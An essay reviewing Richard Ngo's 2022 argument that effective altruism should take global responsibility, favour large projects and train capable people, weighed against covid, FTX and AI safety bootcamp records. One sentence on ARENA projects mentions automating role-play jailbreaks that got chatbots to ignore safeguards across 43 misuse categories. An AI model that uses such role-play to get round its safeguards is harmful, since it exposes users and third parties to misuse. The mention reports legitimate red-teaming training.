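# Richard Ngo's "Three intuitions about effective altruism": responsibility, scale and self-improvement

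## What is the essay, and why does it want effective altruists to be the "adults in the room"?

*Three intuitions about EA*, by Richard Ngo, is a short essay about what the effective altruism community should try to become. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others, and acts on what it finds. Ngo posted the essay to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 15 April 2022, and to his blog, Thinking Complete, the same month as *Three intuitions about effective altruism*. The argument is the same in both versions, but only the forum version includes a proposal that EA student groups run more working groups and fewer reading groups. It also has a three-line summary, which Ngo added on 13 May after a reader, Holly Morgan, told him she had at first passed over the post because she had little sense of what it would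 be about.

Ngo came to EA while studying computer science and philosophy at Oxford, and later spent two years as a research engineer on the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, as he recounts in *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (2021). By the time of the essay he was working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI, as Daniel Filan says in introducing him in the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, from two weeks earlier.

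Ngo's first intuition is that nobody takes responsibility for the world as a whole in a crisis. There are no "adults in the room", and he thinks EA should aim to fill that role. A community with that ambition should ask how much good it can do in total, whereas EA has usually asked how much good each extra dollar does. Large projects also need very capable people, so the community should build a culture of learning that produces them. The argument depends mostly on the first intuition, since Ngo bases the other two on it.

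### The argument from covid

Before the pandemic, Ngo hoped that behind the political squabbling there were serious people who would step forward in a global crisis, but none did. Even New Zealand, which he thinks handled covid incredibly well, looked after its own citizens and did little to speed up vaccines for everyone else. It could, for instance, have allowed human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Other people had already reached the same conclusion by watching climate policy, AI risk or housing, and Ngo does not rank covid as a worse failure than those. But covid made the failure common knowledge, because everyone saw it and knew that everyone else had seen it too.

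Ngo's diagnosis uses the OODA loop, a term from military strategy for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A short loop means a fast response to new information. Ngo grants that governments and other large institutions have many competent people, but says the institutions cannot absorb a new idea and do something new about it, or at least not for decades. Decades of advocacy on climate change produced public awareness, which led to policy. He expects this to be enough to avoid catastrophe, but attributes that to luck. During covid, the loop for changing vaccine regulations was far too long to make a difference.

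The loops are so long because people inside the institutions have no strong incentive to fix problems, and people outside cannot gather talent, ideas and money quickly. According to Ngo, EA can, which makes it roughly suited to fill this gap. He knows of no other group that can move as much talent or spread important new ideas as fast, and of only a few that can deploy as much money as flexibly.

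Ngo does not claim that EA had become the "adults in the room" by 2022. If it had, it would have made much more difference during covid. The pandemic was not a central EA concern, but it was close to one, and he thinks doing more about it would have been worth the effort for EA's reputation alone. Still, he thinks EA came closer to filling that role than almost anyone, because it had warned about pandemics for years, warned about covid early and converged quickly on accurate beliefs.

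Ngo proposes a division of labour in which individuals are responsible for the EA community working well and the community is responsible for the world working well. He does not want each member to feel responsible for the whole planet. He had already described the individual's role in his 2021 post. When something was missing in EA, he used to wonder why the people in charge had not done it, but he later began asking why he had not done it himself.

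The forum comments were few and friendly. Mauricio liked seeing someone set high-level goals for a movement that tends to discuss tactics. Dewi Erwan wanted more people to imagine a problem already solved and work backward to the team that could solve it over a decade. Another commenter wondered how EA could stay agile and trusting as it grew, a worry Ngo shares.

None of them separated the argument's three claims, which are that institutions failed on covid, that EA is faster than those institutions, and that being faster qualifies a group to steer. Somebody could accept the first two and still reject the third.

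### Did institutions fail?

Some certainly did. In a comment on the essay, Lauren Reid, a Canadian physician, wrote that her biggest surprise of the pandemic was the failure of institutions she had always trusted. Her husband, an epidemiologist who works on early warning, tried to alert the Canadian government in early 2020 and took a basket of handmade masks to the emergency operations centre. At her hospital, she told her staff to wear masks before anyone required it and fought a rule against opening windows. Both were mid-career professionals, well placed to change things, but they still found their institutions unresponsive. Her account partly supports Ngo's diagnosis and partly complicates it, since she and her husband were highly motivated but lacked power. Her husband was rewarded with four promotions, but only after 2020.

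Ngo's example is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect people with a virus to test a vaccine. An ordinary vaccine trial needs a very large number of participants because many will never be exposed to the virus. A challenge trial needs far fewer, as Britain's Health Research Authority explained in *Reviewing the world's first COVID-19 challenge study* (2021). *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed using the method against covid as early as March 2020. It also pointed out that a preparatory study would first have to find a dose that infects most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would.

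The British government did take up the idea. Its Vaccine Taskforce commissioned a consortium in early 2020, according to a talk by Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The study received ethics approval on 17 February 2021. Its purpose was to find the smallest dose that causes infection, Science News reported in *The U.K. approved the world's first COVID-19 human challenge trial*. Thirty-six volunteers aged 18 to 30 entered the study between 6 March and 8 July 2021, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. Of the 34 included in the results, 18 became infected and nobody became seriously unwell, according to *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*. The main paper, *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during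 SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (2022), covered the course of infection and came out two weeks before Ngo's essay. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre described the main aim as a safe protocol that later studies could build on.

About a year passed between the proposal and the first volunteer, and the trial came too late to help the first vaccines. This delay supports Ngo. But the Royal Free Hospital, which hosted the study, noted in its announcement that the ethics committee approved the trial in the same week that Britain met its target of offering a first dose to 15 million people. Developers had designed, tested and won approval for vaccines, and a government had organised their delivery to a large part of its population, before anyone ran the preparatory step for the shortcut. On vaccines, at least, Britain's OODA loop did not take decades. Ngo had been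 more careful in conversation with Filan, where he put the world's reaction time at decades for global warming and at months or years for the coronavirus.

It is also unclear how much time the shortcut would have saved. Ordinary trials finish sooner when the disease is widespread, as it was in 2020, because they reach the necessary number of cases quickly.

The vaccine counterexample answers only part of Ngo's complaint. Britain offered those 15 million doses to people in Britain, and New Zealand protected New Zealanders. If his complaint is that nobody took responsibility for everyone, fast national programmes don't rebut it. But then slowness is the wrong explanation, because a government can act quickly and still act only for its own voters, who are the people it answers to. Ngo's account of long OODA loops explains why regulations did not change in time, but not why the quick governments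 were quick only at home. A faster outside group would not obviously fix that.

### Was EA faster?

Ngo credits EA with warning early about the pandemic, but the record is less favourable than the community remembers. On 2 February 2020 the *New York Times* reported that many leading infectious-disease experts thought a pandemic likely, and on 25 February the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the public to prepare for disruption. LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers overlap heavily with EA, published its best-known call to prepare on 28 February.

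Gregory Lewis is a biorisk researcher with a medical background and long involvement in EA. In an April 2020 interview, *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that many EAs he knew had been well ahead of most non-experts in seeing the danger of COVID-19, but not ahead of the experts. When the British government's scientific advisory group released its papers, Lewis found that it had been weeks ahead of the EA discussion on the considerations that mattered. He has since said that it is hard to judge which side did better, because each got enough right and enough wrong for a partisan to find supporting examples. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to base a claim to global responsibility on the comparison.

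The fullest record of action, as opposed to warning, is Jan Kulveit's *What we tried*. Kulveit left AI alignment work for a year to work on covid. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to build a useful forecasting service, concluded that nobody would, and started one, Epidemic Forecasting, with friends from Oxford and the Czech EA group. Its public dashboard combined skilled forecasters' judgments with epidemic models and projected what would happen under different policies. Requests came in faster than the team could handle, so it chose to advise several state governments in Pakistan and join a modelling consortium run by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, and turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people.

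The same group estimated which restrictions reduced transmission, and *Science* accepted the paper about half a year after the work began. The group also advised one large vaccine manufacturer on where to place trial sites, so that enough infections would occur for a quick result. Kulveit thinks this was probably the best bet any EA group made on speeding up vaccines, given what people knew at the time, but it ended up making little difference because covid was common almost everywhere. He estimates, though he is hardly a neutral judge, that all this work made up between a large portion and a majority of EA's impact on the pandemic in its first 18 months.

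This is impressive for a group of friends, but Kulveit's own account suggests that some other groups were at least as fast. His team began modelling the effect of restrictions in mid-March 2020, and on 30 March a team at Imperial College London published the estimates that shaped policy around the world. His volunteers built a database of government measures, and a team five minutes' walk away in Oxford released a bigger one at about the same time. Kulveit and Gavin Leech, in *How we failed* (2022), credit the global spread of homemade masks largely to Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer with no connection to the LessWrong circle. They think his campaign probably brought mask-wearing forward by weeks in Western countries.

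EA funding was similarly uneven. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit representing people willing to join challenge trials, began in April 2020 and signed up nearly 40,000 potential volunteers, by its own count in *Mission, Goals & Principles* (2020). In May, Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to EA, recommended a $500,000 grant to it, according to the grant page *1Day Sooner* (2020). That much money a month after founding is just what Ngo has in mind. But in June, Epidemic Forecasting needed between $100,000 and $500,000 to build a dashboard that might have given Western countries about three months' warning of later waves. A funder outside EA agreed to pay, but neither Oxford nor the funder could bend its rules in time, and no EA funder stepped in. Kulveit and Leech, who declare their interest, still rate EA funding as much less inadequate than the rest of the world's, but would not call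 it reliable.

EA money had also supported specialist biorisk organisations before the pandemic. In 2021 John Halstead asked on the EA Forum, in *How well did EA-funded biorisk organisations do on Covid?*, whether anyone had reviewed their performance. One commenter said that experts at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had advised against homemade masks in early March 2020 and reversed themselves within the month. Others noted that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's preparedness index had ranked the United States and Britain at the top. Defenders of the Johns Hopkins centre answered that it should be compared with other public-health bodies, many of which did worse. That may be right, but Ngo's standard is higher than matching the better public-health bodies.

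Small EA teams could start useful work within weeks, and money sometimes followed as quickly, so the evidence supports a modest version of the speed claim. But the comparisons with Imperial College and Ludwig contradict Ngo's stronger claim that no other group moves talent or ideas as fast.

### Does speed qualify a group to steer?

Even if EA were the fastest group in the world, moving quickly through an OODA loop would help only if it did the orienting stage well. Lewis's complaint to Lempel and colleagues was about this stage. He described much of the EA discussion as a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity", in which clever people rediscovered points from epidemiology textbooks and then lectured the professionals. Several of his acquaintances with relevant training found it bad enough to think about leaving. Lewis was fallible too, and one of the ideas he thought risky was cloth masks for the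 public, which Kulveit and Leech count as Ludwig's triumph.

People who react early to a crisis can also be slow to change course. Kulveit and Leech praise the early reactions of EAs and LessWrong users to Covid, but say the same people clung to precautions through 2021, even after estimates of the fatality rate had improved and after vaccination. They add that these people tended to treat anything from an official body as false, including careful research summaries from the FDA. A group that has learned to distrust institutions may be poorly suited to running one, or even to seeing what a government can do.

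Being right early also helped only when somebody with authority wanted the advice. According to Kulveit and Leech, the American rationalists were right about masks early and were only a few introductions away from senior health officials, but American policy did not change. In Britain, where one LessWrong reader, Dominic Cummings, was the prime minister's chief adviser, the community's ideas had influence. In the Czech Republic, Kulveit helped design contact tracing and an automatic system for adjusting restrictions, and helped run the scientific group that guided the government from March to June 2021. When a reader of *What we tried* asked why the country had still fared so badly after the first wave, he answered that it had changed its health minister four times and that the ministers differed greatly in how much they wanted outside advice. He also thought that comparing death rates with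 neighbouring countries was misleading, because Czech reporting was better.

Ngo knew this. In 2021 he wrote that EAs tended to lack experience of political manoeuvring in large organisations because they trusted each other so much, and that he had badly underrated the skill of getting unusual things done inside a bureaucracy. He also thought that EA had more ambitious goals than almost any academic field, but far weaker means of generating and checking ideas. Both are serious weaknesses in a group that might steer humanity, and moving quickly wouldn't fix either.

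Some of the slowness may be worthwhile. Part of the year Britain spent on its challenge trial went to safety planning and ethics review, which most people would want before doctors infect healthy volunteers with a new virus. An outside group can skip such steps partly because fewer people have the right to stop it.

### Responsibility and control

Ben Hoffman argued in *Against responsibility* (2017), five years before Ngo's essay, that EAs should stop trying to take responsibility for the world. Hoffman reasoned that people try to control what they take responsibility for, so taking responsibility for everything means trying to control everything.

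Ngo argues that if you hold yourself responsible for whatever happens, and believe that a few thousand dollars will save a life, then your coffee money isn't really yours, because someone poorer has a better claim to it. The same reasoning applies to money that other people waste. If Alice gives to sick puppies and Bob gives to malaria prevention, you would rather Bob had the money, even if you are Bob. Once you have given up your own right to spend as you please, you have no principled reason to respect Alice's. You may still leave her alone, but only because you prefer to or because it is tactically useful.

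Hoffman thinks this goes badly even for people who mean well. Anyone with any goal can adopt a plan that begins with getting control of everything, so the planners all compete for control and never get to the good they meant to do. The world is left with their methods, which are to treat other people as threats to the plan, tell them simplified stories and keep information from them. Others in the movement freeze because they can't weigh the consequences of every act for the universe, until somebody tells them what to do and how much is enough.

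Ngo's division of labour deals fairly well with the problem of people freezing up. Hoffman had complained that if each person is responsible for everything, the same responsibility is counted many times. Under Ngo's scheme, each member has a smaller, more manageable job and can do it without feeling that every death is a personal failure.

Moving universal responsibility from the person to the community, as Ngo does, helps much less with the problem of control, because the responsibility is still universal. Hoffman anticipated something like this. He wrote that if another party looks better able to run things than you are, the same reasoning implies that you should join them and hand over what you can. A member who serves EA so that EA can steer the world fits that description uncomfortably well. The double-counting also recurs between groups, since a government or a rival movement could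 also decide that it is the adult in the room. One commenter told Hoffman that consequentialism makes people responsible only for what they can control. That is fair as philosophy, but it is little reassurance about a community that aims to become capable of more.

Ngo could reply that he means the capacity to take in new ideas and act on them, which he explicitly distinguishes from being in charge or having a lot of power. Hoffman left room for this reply in October 2017, when he told a reader that letting your influence grow without limit is different from trying to control outcomes in detail. His warning was about reducing other people's agency so that more decisions depend on you. Most of EA's covid work avoided this. Kulveit's team showed governments what would follow from each option and left the choice to them, and 1Day Sooner spoke for people who had volunteered.

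But advising is much less than steering. If the community may only advise, it cannot be responsible for how the world turns out, since a new minister may lose interest in its advice. Making it responsible for outcomes would give it a standing reason to want more than an adviser's role, and Hoffman's argument would apply again. Ngo did not say in 2022 which of these roles he meant, though by 2024 he was himself warning against trying to "ensure" good outcomes.

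## Is "how much good in total?" a different question from "how much good per dollar?"

Ngo's second intuition is about how a community that means to steer the world through crises should choose its projects. He calls EA's habit of asking what each extra unit of money or time achieves "marginalism". He admits that with finite resources this is in some sense tautologically equivalent to asking about the total, since spending a budget so that no dollar could do more good elsewhere also does the most good overall. But he is bothered by how the marginal question affects the people who ask it, because someone used to comparing uses of the next dollar will rarely think up a project that needs a hundred million dollars.

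Ngo thinks the question for the most exciting projects is whether they can work at all, because success would be worth any investment the community could realistically make. He compares this to the mindset of startup investors, who expect most of their companies to fail and earn their returns from a few that become enormous. He also links it to the EA idea of "megaprojects", which the EA Forum's topic page *Megaprojects* defines as projects that could spend $100 million or more a year.

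### One budget, two ways of counting

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money. Small grants do 3 units of good per unit of money. A large project does nothing with less than 80 units of money, but with 80 it has an even chance of doing 1,000 units of good. A funder who ranks options by what the next unit of money would do always picks the grants, because the first unit given to the project does nothing. The whole budget then goes to grants and does 300 units of good. A funder who compares whole plans can see that giving 80 units of money to the project does an expected 500 units of good, and giving the other 20 to grants does 60 more, for an expected total of 560.

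Counting good per dollar gives the same answer if the funder counts all the dollars in the project, so the example supports Ngo less than it seems to. An expected 500 units of good for 80 units of money is 6.25 per unit of money, about twice what the grants achieve. The ranking went wrong because the funder divided the project into pieces too small to do anything. So the dispute is about which unit to evaluate, and which one people choose by habit.

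Thinking at the margin can still lead to a worse outcome. If a hundred donors hold one unit each, and each asks what that unit would do alone, they all buy grants and the project never starts, even if they would all prefer it. Somebody has to look at the pooled budget, and in Ngo's first intuition that is roughly the community's job. If the pool held only 50 units, it couldn't fund the project and the grants would be the right choice, so a poor movement loses little by thinking at the margin.

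Three months before Ngo, a forum writer called MichaelA made a similar argument in *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*. He treated efficiency as a proxy for total impact that becomes less useful as money becomes plentiful. A commenter illustrated this with a movement that has $2 billion and can always fall back on a charity that does one unit of good per $2,000. The movement can also pay for research that finds either a small project doing 1,000 units of good for $100,000 or a big one doing 200,000 units for $100 million. The small project is five times as efficient as the big one, but finding it brings the movement's total to 1,151,800 units, while finding the big one brings it to 1,300,850 (after correcting a slip in the commenter's addition). The big project adds more because it moves $100 million from the fallback charity to work that does four times as much good per dollar.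 The commenter also included a billion-dollar project that did less good per dollar than the fallback, which makes it not worth funding at any size.

Another commenter thought that doubling a project's size was the same as doubling its efficiency. MichaelA correctly replied that doubling the size also doubles the cost and takes up staff whom other projects need. This is a good reason to keep asking the per-dollar question, even for a movement with more money than it can easily spend.

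So far a failed project has only wasted its money. If failure instead does 1,000 units of harm, the project's expected value drops to zero, and the plan that includes it is worth only the 60 units from the leftover grants, compared with 300 from spending everything on grants. Any harm above 520 units makes spending everything on grants the better choice. The chance of success the project needs to be worth backing rises from 24% when failure is harmless to 62% when failure does 1,000 units of harm.

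"Can we make it work at all?" is therefore a poor question to lead with when failure would hurt people. Startup investors can lead with it because they can lose only their stake. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, drew this contrast a month after Ngo's essay, in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022). He wrote that the worst that generally happens to a company is bankruptcy, but that the harm from a project that aims to do good is "basically unbounded". He still thought that EAs erred on the side of caution, and pointed out that people criticise organisations for their mistakes but hardly ever criticise anyone for failing to found one.

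### Having ideas and recognising good ones

Ngo also expects a focus on scale to move effort from evaluating projects to generating them, since the hardest part is finding any lever that would have a big effect on the world. His example is a scientist who notices something that existing theories can't explain. If the scientist first tries to work out whether understanding it would be good or bad for the world, they will make slow progress and may stop looking. A curious scientist is more likely to find a lever that nobody else knows about, and can decide afterwards what to do with it.

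A longer list of ideas is more likely to contain an excellent one, which supports Ngo's view up to a point. If one idea in a hundred is excellent, a list of ten has about a 10% chance of containing an excellent idea, and a list of a hundred has about a 63% chance. But a funder who can't tell the ideas apart and picks one at random has a 1% chance of success with either list. Even a judge who approves every excellent idea and only 5% of the rest would approve about one excellent idea and five weak ones out of a hundred, so any approved idea would have roughly a one in six chance of being excellent. Improving those odds takes better evaluation rather than a longer list, and Ngo wants relatively less of the effort to go into evaluation.

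Scientists use experiments to find out when they are wrong. Funders can run experiments too, by paying for small trials. In MacAskill's toy example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 of them achieve nothing. The last one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's weakest current spending. The $10 million of grants has bought a gain worth $20 million. The project's size matters, because one that could absorb only $40 million would have brought a gain of $8 million, less than the grants cost. The example also relies on the trials giving a clear result, and Ngo says that EAs get feedback far more slowly than entrepreneurs do.

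Ngo's picture of EA as historically marginalist leaves out some of its history. Since 2016 Open Philanthropy has practised "hits-based giving", funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will account for most of the good. It said it was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail. To explain why, it compared a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths with a $1 million grant that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and called them equally good. This comparison applies per-dollar reasoning to risk, and because both grants are the same size, it also shows that a funder can take bigger risks without spending more.

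Some of the foundation's best results cost little compared with the megaprojects under discussion. When it began funding work on farm animals in 2016, the largest advocacy groups each had budgets of a few million dollars a year. Within a few years, their campaigns had won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies, according to Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy under the foundation's new name. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to sometimes favour safer grants. A philanthropist who passes over a safe project for a doomed one may never find out, because the mistake doesn't show up as a financial loss the way it would for a startup investor.

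Malaria shows how hard it is to settle such choices even afterwards. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo thought it likely that EA's promotion of bednets would come to look like a major distraction from vaccines and gene drives. MacAskill estimated in 2022 that the Against Malaria Foundation, the bednet charity that EAs favour, had saved around 100,000 lives. Coefficient Giving reports that its gene-drive funding has advanced the science but not yet saved anyone. Ngo may still turn out to be right, since one successful technology could do more good than decades of nets, but buying the nets was still worthwhile.

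### The money behind the ambition

The call for scale came when EA had far more money than it knew how to spend. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA, though this could easily be off by $10 billion. The community was giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total. In August 2021 Benjamin Todd, then the head of 80,000 Hours, called on Twitter for megaprojects. In a talk that October, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said that many EA projects would struggle to use more than $10 million a year well.

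MacAskill concluded in May 2022 that projects able to grow, even less cost-effective ones, had become more valuable relative to projects that did the most good per dollar. He knew that growth would be difficult. The Gates Foundation had scaled up its giving more than any other foundation, but it was distributing about $6 billion a year, less than half of what he estimated its founders' and Warren Buffett's pledged wealth would earn.

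EA's money peaked at close to $50 billion in mid-2022, according to *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, and about half of that, $24 billion, was the paper wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had secretly moved customers' money to a hedge fund he also owned, and at least $1 billion of it was lost, according to the Vox article *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

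This does not refute the startup mindset, because fraud is a different failing from ambition, and many people attempt enormous projects without taking their customers' deposits. MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". Bankman-Fried was not a product of the focus on scale in particular, either. According to Todd's 2021 talk, he met EA in 2012, when MacAskill came to MIT to argue for one of EA's most marginalist ideas, earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the proceeds.

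The collapse does weaken the comparison with investors. If FTX had only lost its value, its backers would have lost their stakes and many charities would have lost their grants. EA's planners had allowed for that, and 80,000 Hours had warned in 2021 that the company's value could easily fall by 80%. They had not allowed for a failure whose losses fell on customers who had never agreed to bear them. Their planning resembled the large plan in the worked example when the harm is left out of the total.

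It also weakened the evidence that aiming high works. Todd had reasoned that one of EA's roughly 1,000 most engaged members had become the richest person in the world under 30, which was "pretty good odds". MacAskill had calculated that even if Bankman-Fried were the only one of the 7,000 people who had signed EA's giving pledge to ever give anything, a pledge would still be worth $2 million on average. That was thirty times an earlier estimate that some had called too optimistic. Both arguments depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune, which was gone six months after MacAskill published his argument. Any strategy that relies on rare successes has this weakness, because a movement will have few successes to learn from and may be wrong about the biggest one.

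80,000 Hours announced changes to its advice in May 2023. It still thought that many people underrate ambition, but it put more stress on the dangers and toned down its language about maximising. It considered it plausible, though not certain, that Bankman-Fried's "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind FTX's collapse. Todd's slogan in 2021 had been to limit your downsides and then aim high, and by limiting downsides he mostly meant having a backup plan for your own career. The revised advice was to limit the downsides for the world as well. That addition improves the startup mindset, and Ngo's essay would have been better with it.

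### New money and old trust

The question is open again because Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026) calculates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that four days later, the company's public benefit fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion. That is three times EA's total committed funding in 2021. The figure excludes the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, which the company's filing describes as voluntary and revocable.

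It is too early to call this EA money, because the founders have not chosen recipients and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But non-profits close to EA are preparing for some of it, and they face the same problem as in 2021, on a larger scale. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, said, "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

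Some EAs had been uneasy for months. Abraham Rowe, who was leaving his job to start a charity with a very narrow aim, wrote in May that the expected money was bringing back the atmosphere of the FTX years. In those years, he wrote in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), getting funded had required little more than sounding like an EA. He added that Anthropic is a legitimate company and that he suspected no fraud there. He was worried about motives. He kept receiving signals that he should move to San Francisco and take a better-paid job closer to power, even though every comparison he had made on paper favoured the charity.

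One of Rowe's readers objected that FTX's foundation had funded only long-term causes, so work on global poverty and animal welfare had stayed short of money. Rowe agreed that he had generalised too far. The same reader pointed out that cash transfers and stockpiles of protective equipment could absorb enormous sums without any EA staff. If so, a movement can do a great deal of good in total without inventing megaprojects. Another reader thought it better to argue about particular projects than about general vibes. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't resolve Rowe's concern, because people whose income depends on a project are not well placed to judge it.

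Ngo partly anticipated this in 2022, when he wrote that EA moved fast because it had a high concentration of talent, a great deal of trust and few enough people to coordinate easily, and that larger projects would slowly erode all of these. This is awkward for the essay, since the first intuition depends on EA's speed and acting on the second would reduce it. Ngo was very uncertain what to do about the erosion, but his one wild guess was that EA might be the group best placed to use AI to solve its internal coordination problems.

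Trust may be harder to replace than coordination. EAs used to show their sincerity by living frugally, which MacAskill said worked because living on rice and beans is easier for sincere people than for pretenders. Generous salaries remove that signal. One of Rowe's readers already saw more organisations "functionally cosplaying" an interest in EA to get grants, and Rowe feared that growth would cost the community the narrowness and trust that had led it to unusual opportunities. A grantmaker who can no longer tell who is sincere will approve more weak ideas. If the judge in the earlier example wrongly approved 20% of weak ideas instead of 5%, an approved idea's chance of being excellent would fall from about one in six to about one in twenty.

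## Should a movement train capable people or recruit them?

Larger projects need more capable people as well as more money. Ngo's third intuition is about whether a movement should recruit people who already have the skills it needs or teach those skills to others. He thinks EA could overdo either. Too much recruiting creates a culture of competition and insecurity, while too much teaching takes a lot of effort and may be inefficient. In 2022 he thought EA could still find plenty of good people just by looking for them. He expected teaching to matter more in the longer term, especially if EA kept recruiting school pupils and young undergraduates. He later listed such recruiting as a form of power-seeking.

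### The founder's culture

Ngo's model is the startup world, which he finds surprisingly non-judgemental given how much depends on a handful of founders. He takes its message to be that anyone can be a great entrepreneur if they try hard enough. He thinks this message pushes people to learn and attracts ambitious people who want to improve.

Taken literally, the message is false, since most people who try hard will not be among the few big winners. It could still be worth telling newcomers if nobody can pick the winners in advance. There is a little evidence that picking them is hard in AI safety, where EA has built most of its training programmes. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's ratings of how promising 60 junior researchers were. The average rating hardly changed over time, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point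 on a ten-point scale. Of the two who did best, one had started out as "somewhat above average" and the other as "below average".

An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, replied that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other twelve combined. The organiser could not remember anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted becoming one of the best. Both observations may be true if selectors can tell strong applicants from weak ones but cannot reliably rank the strong ones.

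Ngo concedes that EA gets feedback much more slowly than founders do, so trying fast and failing fast helps it less. If each ambitious attempt has a one in ten chance of working, someone who learns within a year whether an attempt worked can make five attempts in five years, with about a 41% chance of at least one success. Someone who has to wait five years to find out can make only one attempt in that time, with a 10% chance of success.

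Slow feedback also makes the friendly culture harder to copy. People in startups can encourage everyone because customers will eventually decide which companies survive. In EA, grantmakers and hiring managers largely make that judgement, so newcomers have good reason to worry about what those people think of them. A reader of the essay raised a related question: if many successful entrepreneurs peak in their mid-forties after several failures, how should EA keep talented people for that long?

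Schools have tested something like Ngo's message by teaching pupils that they can develop their abilities, a belief known as a growth mindset. *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* compares two large reviews of these trials. Burnette and colleagues, using 53 samples, found that the teaching raised achievement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 56th percentile. They expected the effects of future programmes to range from −0.08 to 0.35. Macnamara and Burgoyne, using 79 samples, found an effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for publication bias. According to *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, the 0.14 figure applies to well-run programmes for the pupils researchers expected to benefit most, such as those with low grades.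 For other pupils, whom EA's student recruits probably resemble more, the effect was 0.04. These results mainly give a reason not to expect much from the message alone. They don't refute Ngo, because short lessons for teenagers are a poor test of a culture that adults might live in for years.

### Reading groups and working groups

One of Ngo's two examples of teaching is MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It first ran in January 2022, with 28 participants. They programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day and built working versions of language models such as GPT-2 from scratch. Redwood Research hired three of the teaching assistants and three of the participants, although about two thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job immediately.

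Redwood ran MLAB twice. MLAB's material then became one of the main sources for ARENA, a London bootcamp that still runs (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023, *ARENA 2.0*).

Ngo's other example, AGI Safety Fundamentals, is a course whose curriculum he designed. It grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021 and became BlueDot Impact the following year. Dewi Erwan, who had commented on Ngo's essay, now runs the organisation. It has trained more than 10,000 people, raised $71 million and moved its headquarters to San Francisco, according to its *About us* page.

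AGI Safety Fundamentals therefore fits oddly with Ngo's most concrete proposal, that EA student groups should replace many of their reading groups with working groups. In the 2022 course, participants worked through a fixed list of readings and met to discuss them, guided by a few open-ended questions. The organisers usually did not know who had done the reading, and often not even who had attended.

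The members of a working group, by contrast, make something. Ngo suggested machine-learning projects or reports on relevant topics, and thought most of the EA students he knew could do novel work of this kind, especially together. Some of ARENA's final projects in 2023 may be the kind of work he had in mind. In one, participants automated a method of getting chatbots to ignore their safeguards by playing characters, and tested it on three language models across 43 categories of misuse. A group with no programmers might spend a term comparing several countries' pandemic plans, then send its report to an official who could use it.

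Working groups partly solve the problem of slow feedback, because code that doesn't work usually fails straight away. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood gave this as his main reason for having MLAB's participants build small things instead of reading papers. ARENA's participants seem to agree, since in 2026 they complained that the exercises on testing language models gave less immediate feedback than the rest of the course. They also guessed that they could have learned that week's material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for the material on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it.

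But code that runs may still be useless. Students can improve their skills through quick feedback without learning whether a project was worth doing. To judge that, they probably need some of the reading. MLAB's participants were surprised by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Students who did only the practical half would become better engineers without learning much about what to build. Ngo asked for fewer reading groups rather than none, which seems about right.

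### Did the training work?

The programmes' own figures look encouraging:

| Programme | People | What they did afterwards | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2022 course | 342 accepted | 123 worked roughly full-time on AI safety by early 2024, up from 18 at the start | £440 per student |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | More than 10,000 trained | 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months | No figure per student |
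| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 finished | 6 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up | No figure per student |
| MATS, 2026 | 446 fellows over four years | About 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security | $27,000 per fellow for stipend and computing, plus housing, meals and travel |

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. Its 80% figure comes from a recruitment post. MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but it treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

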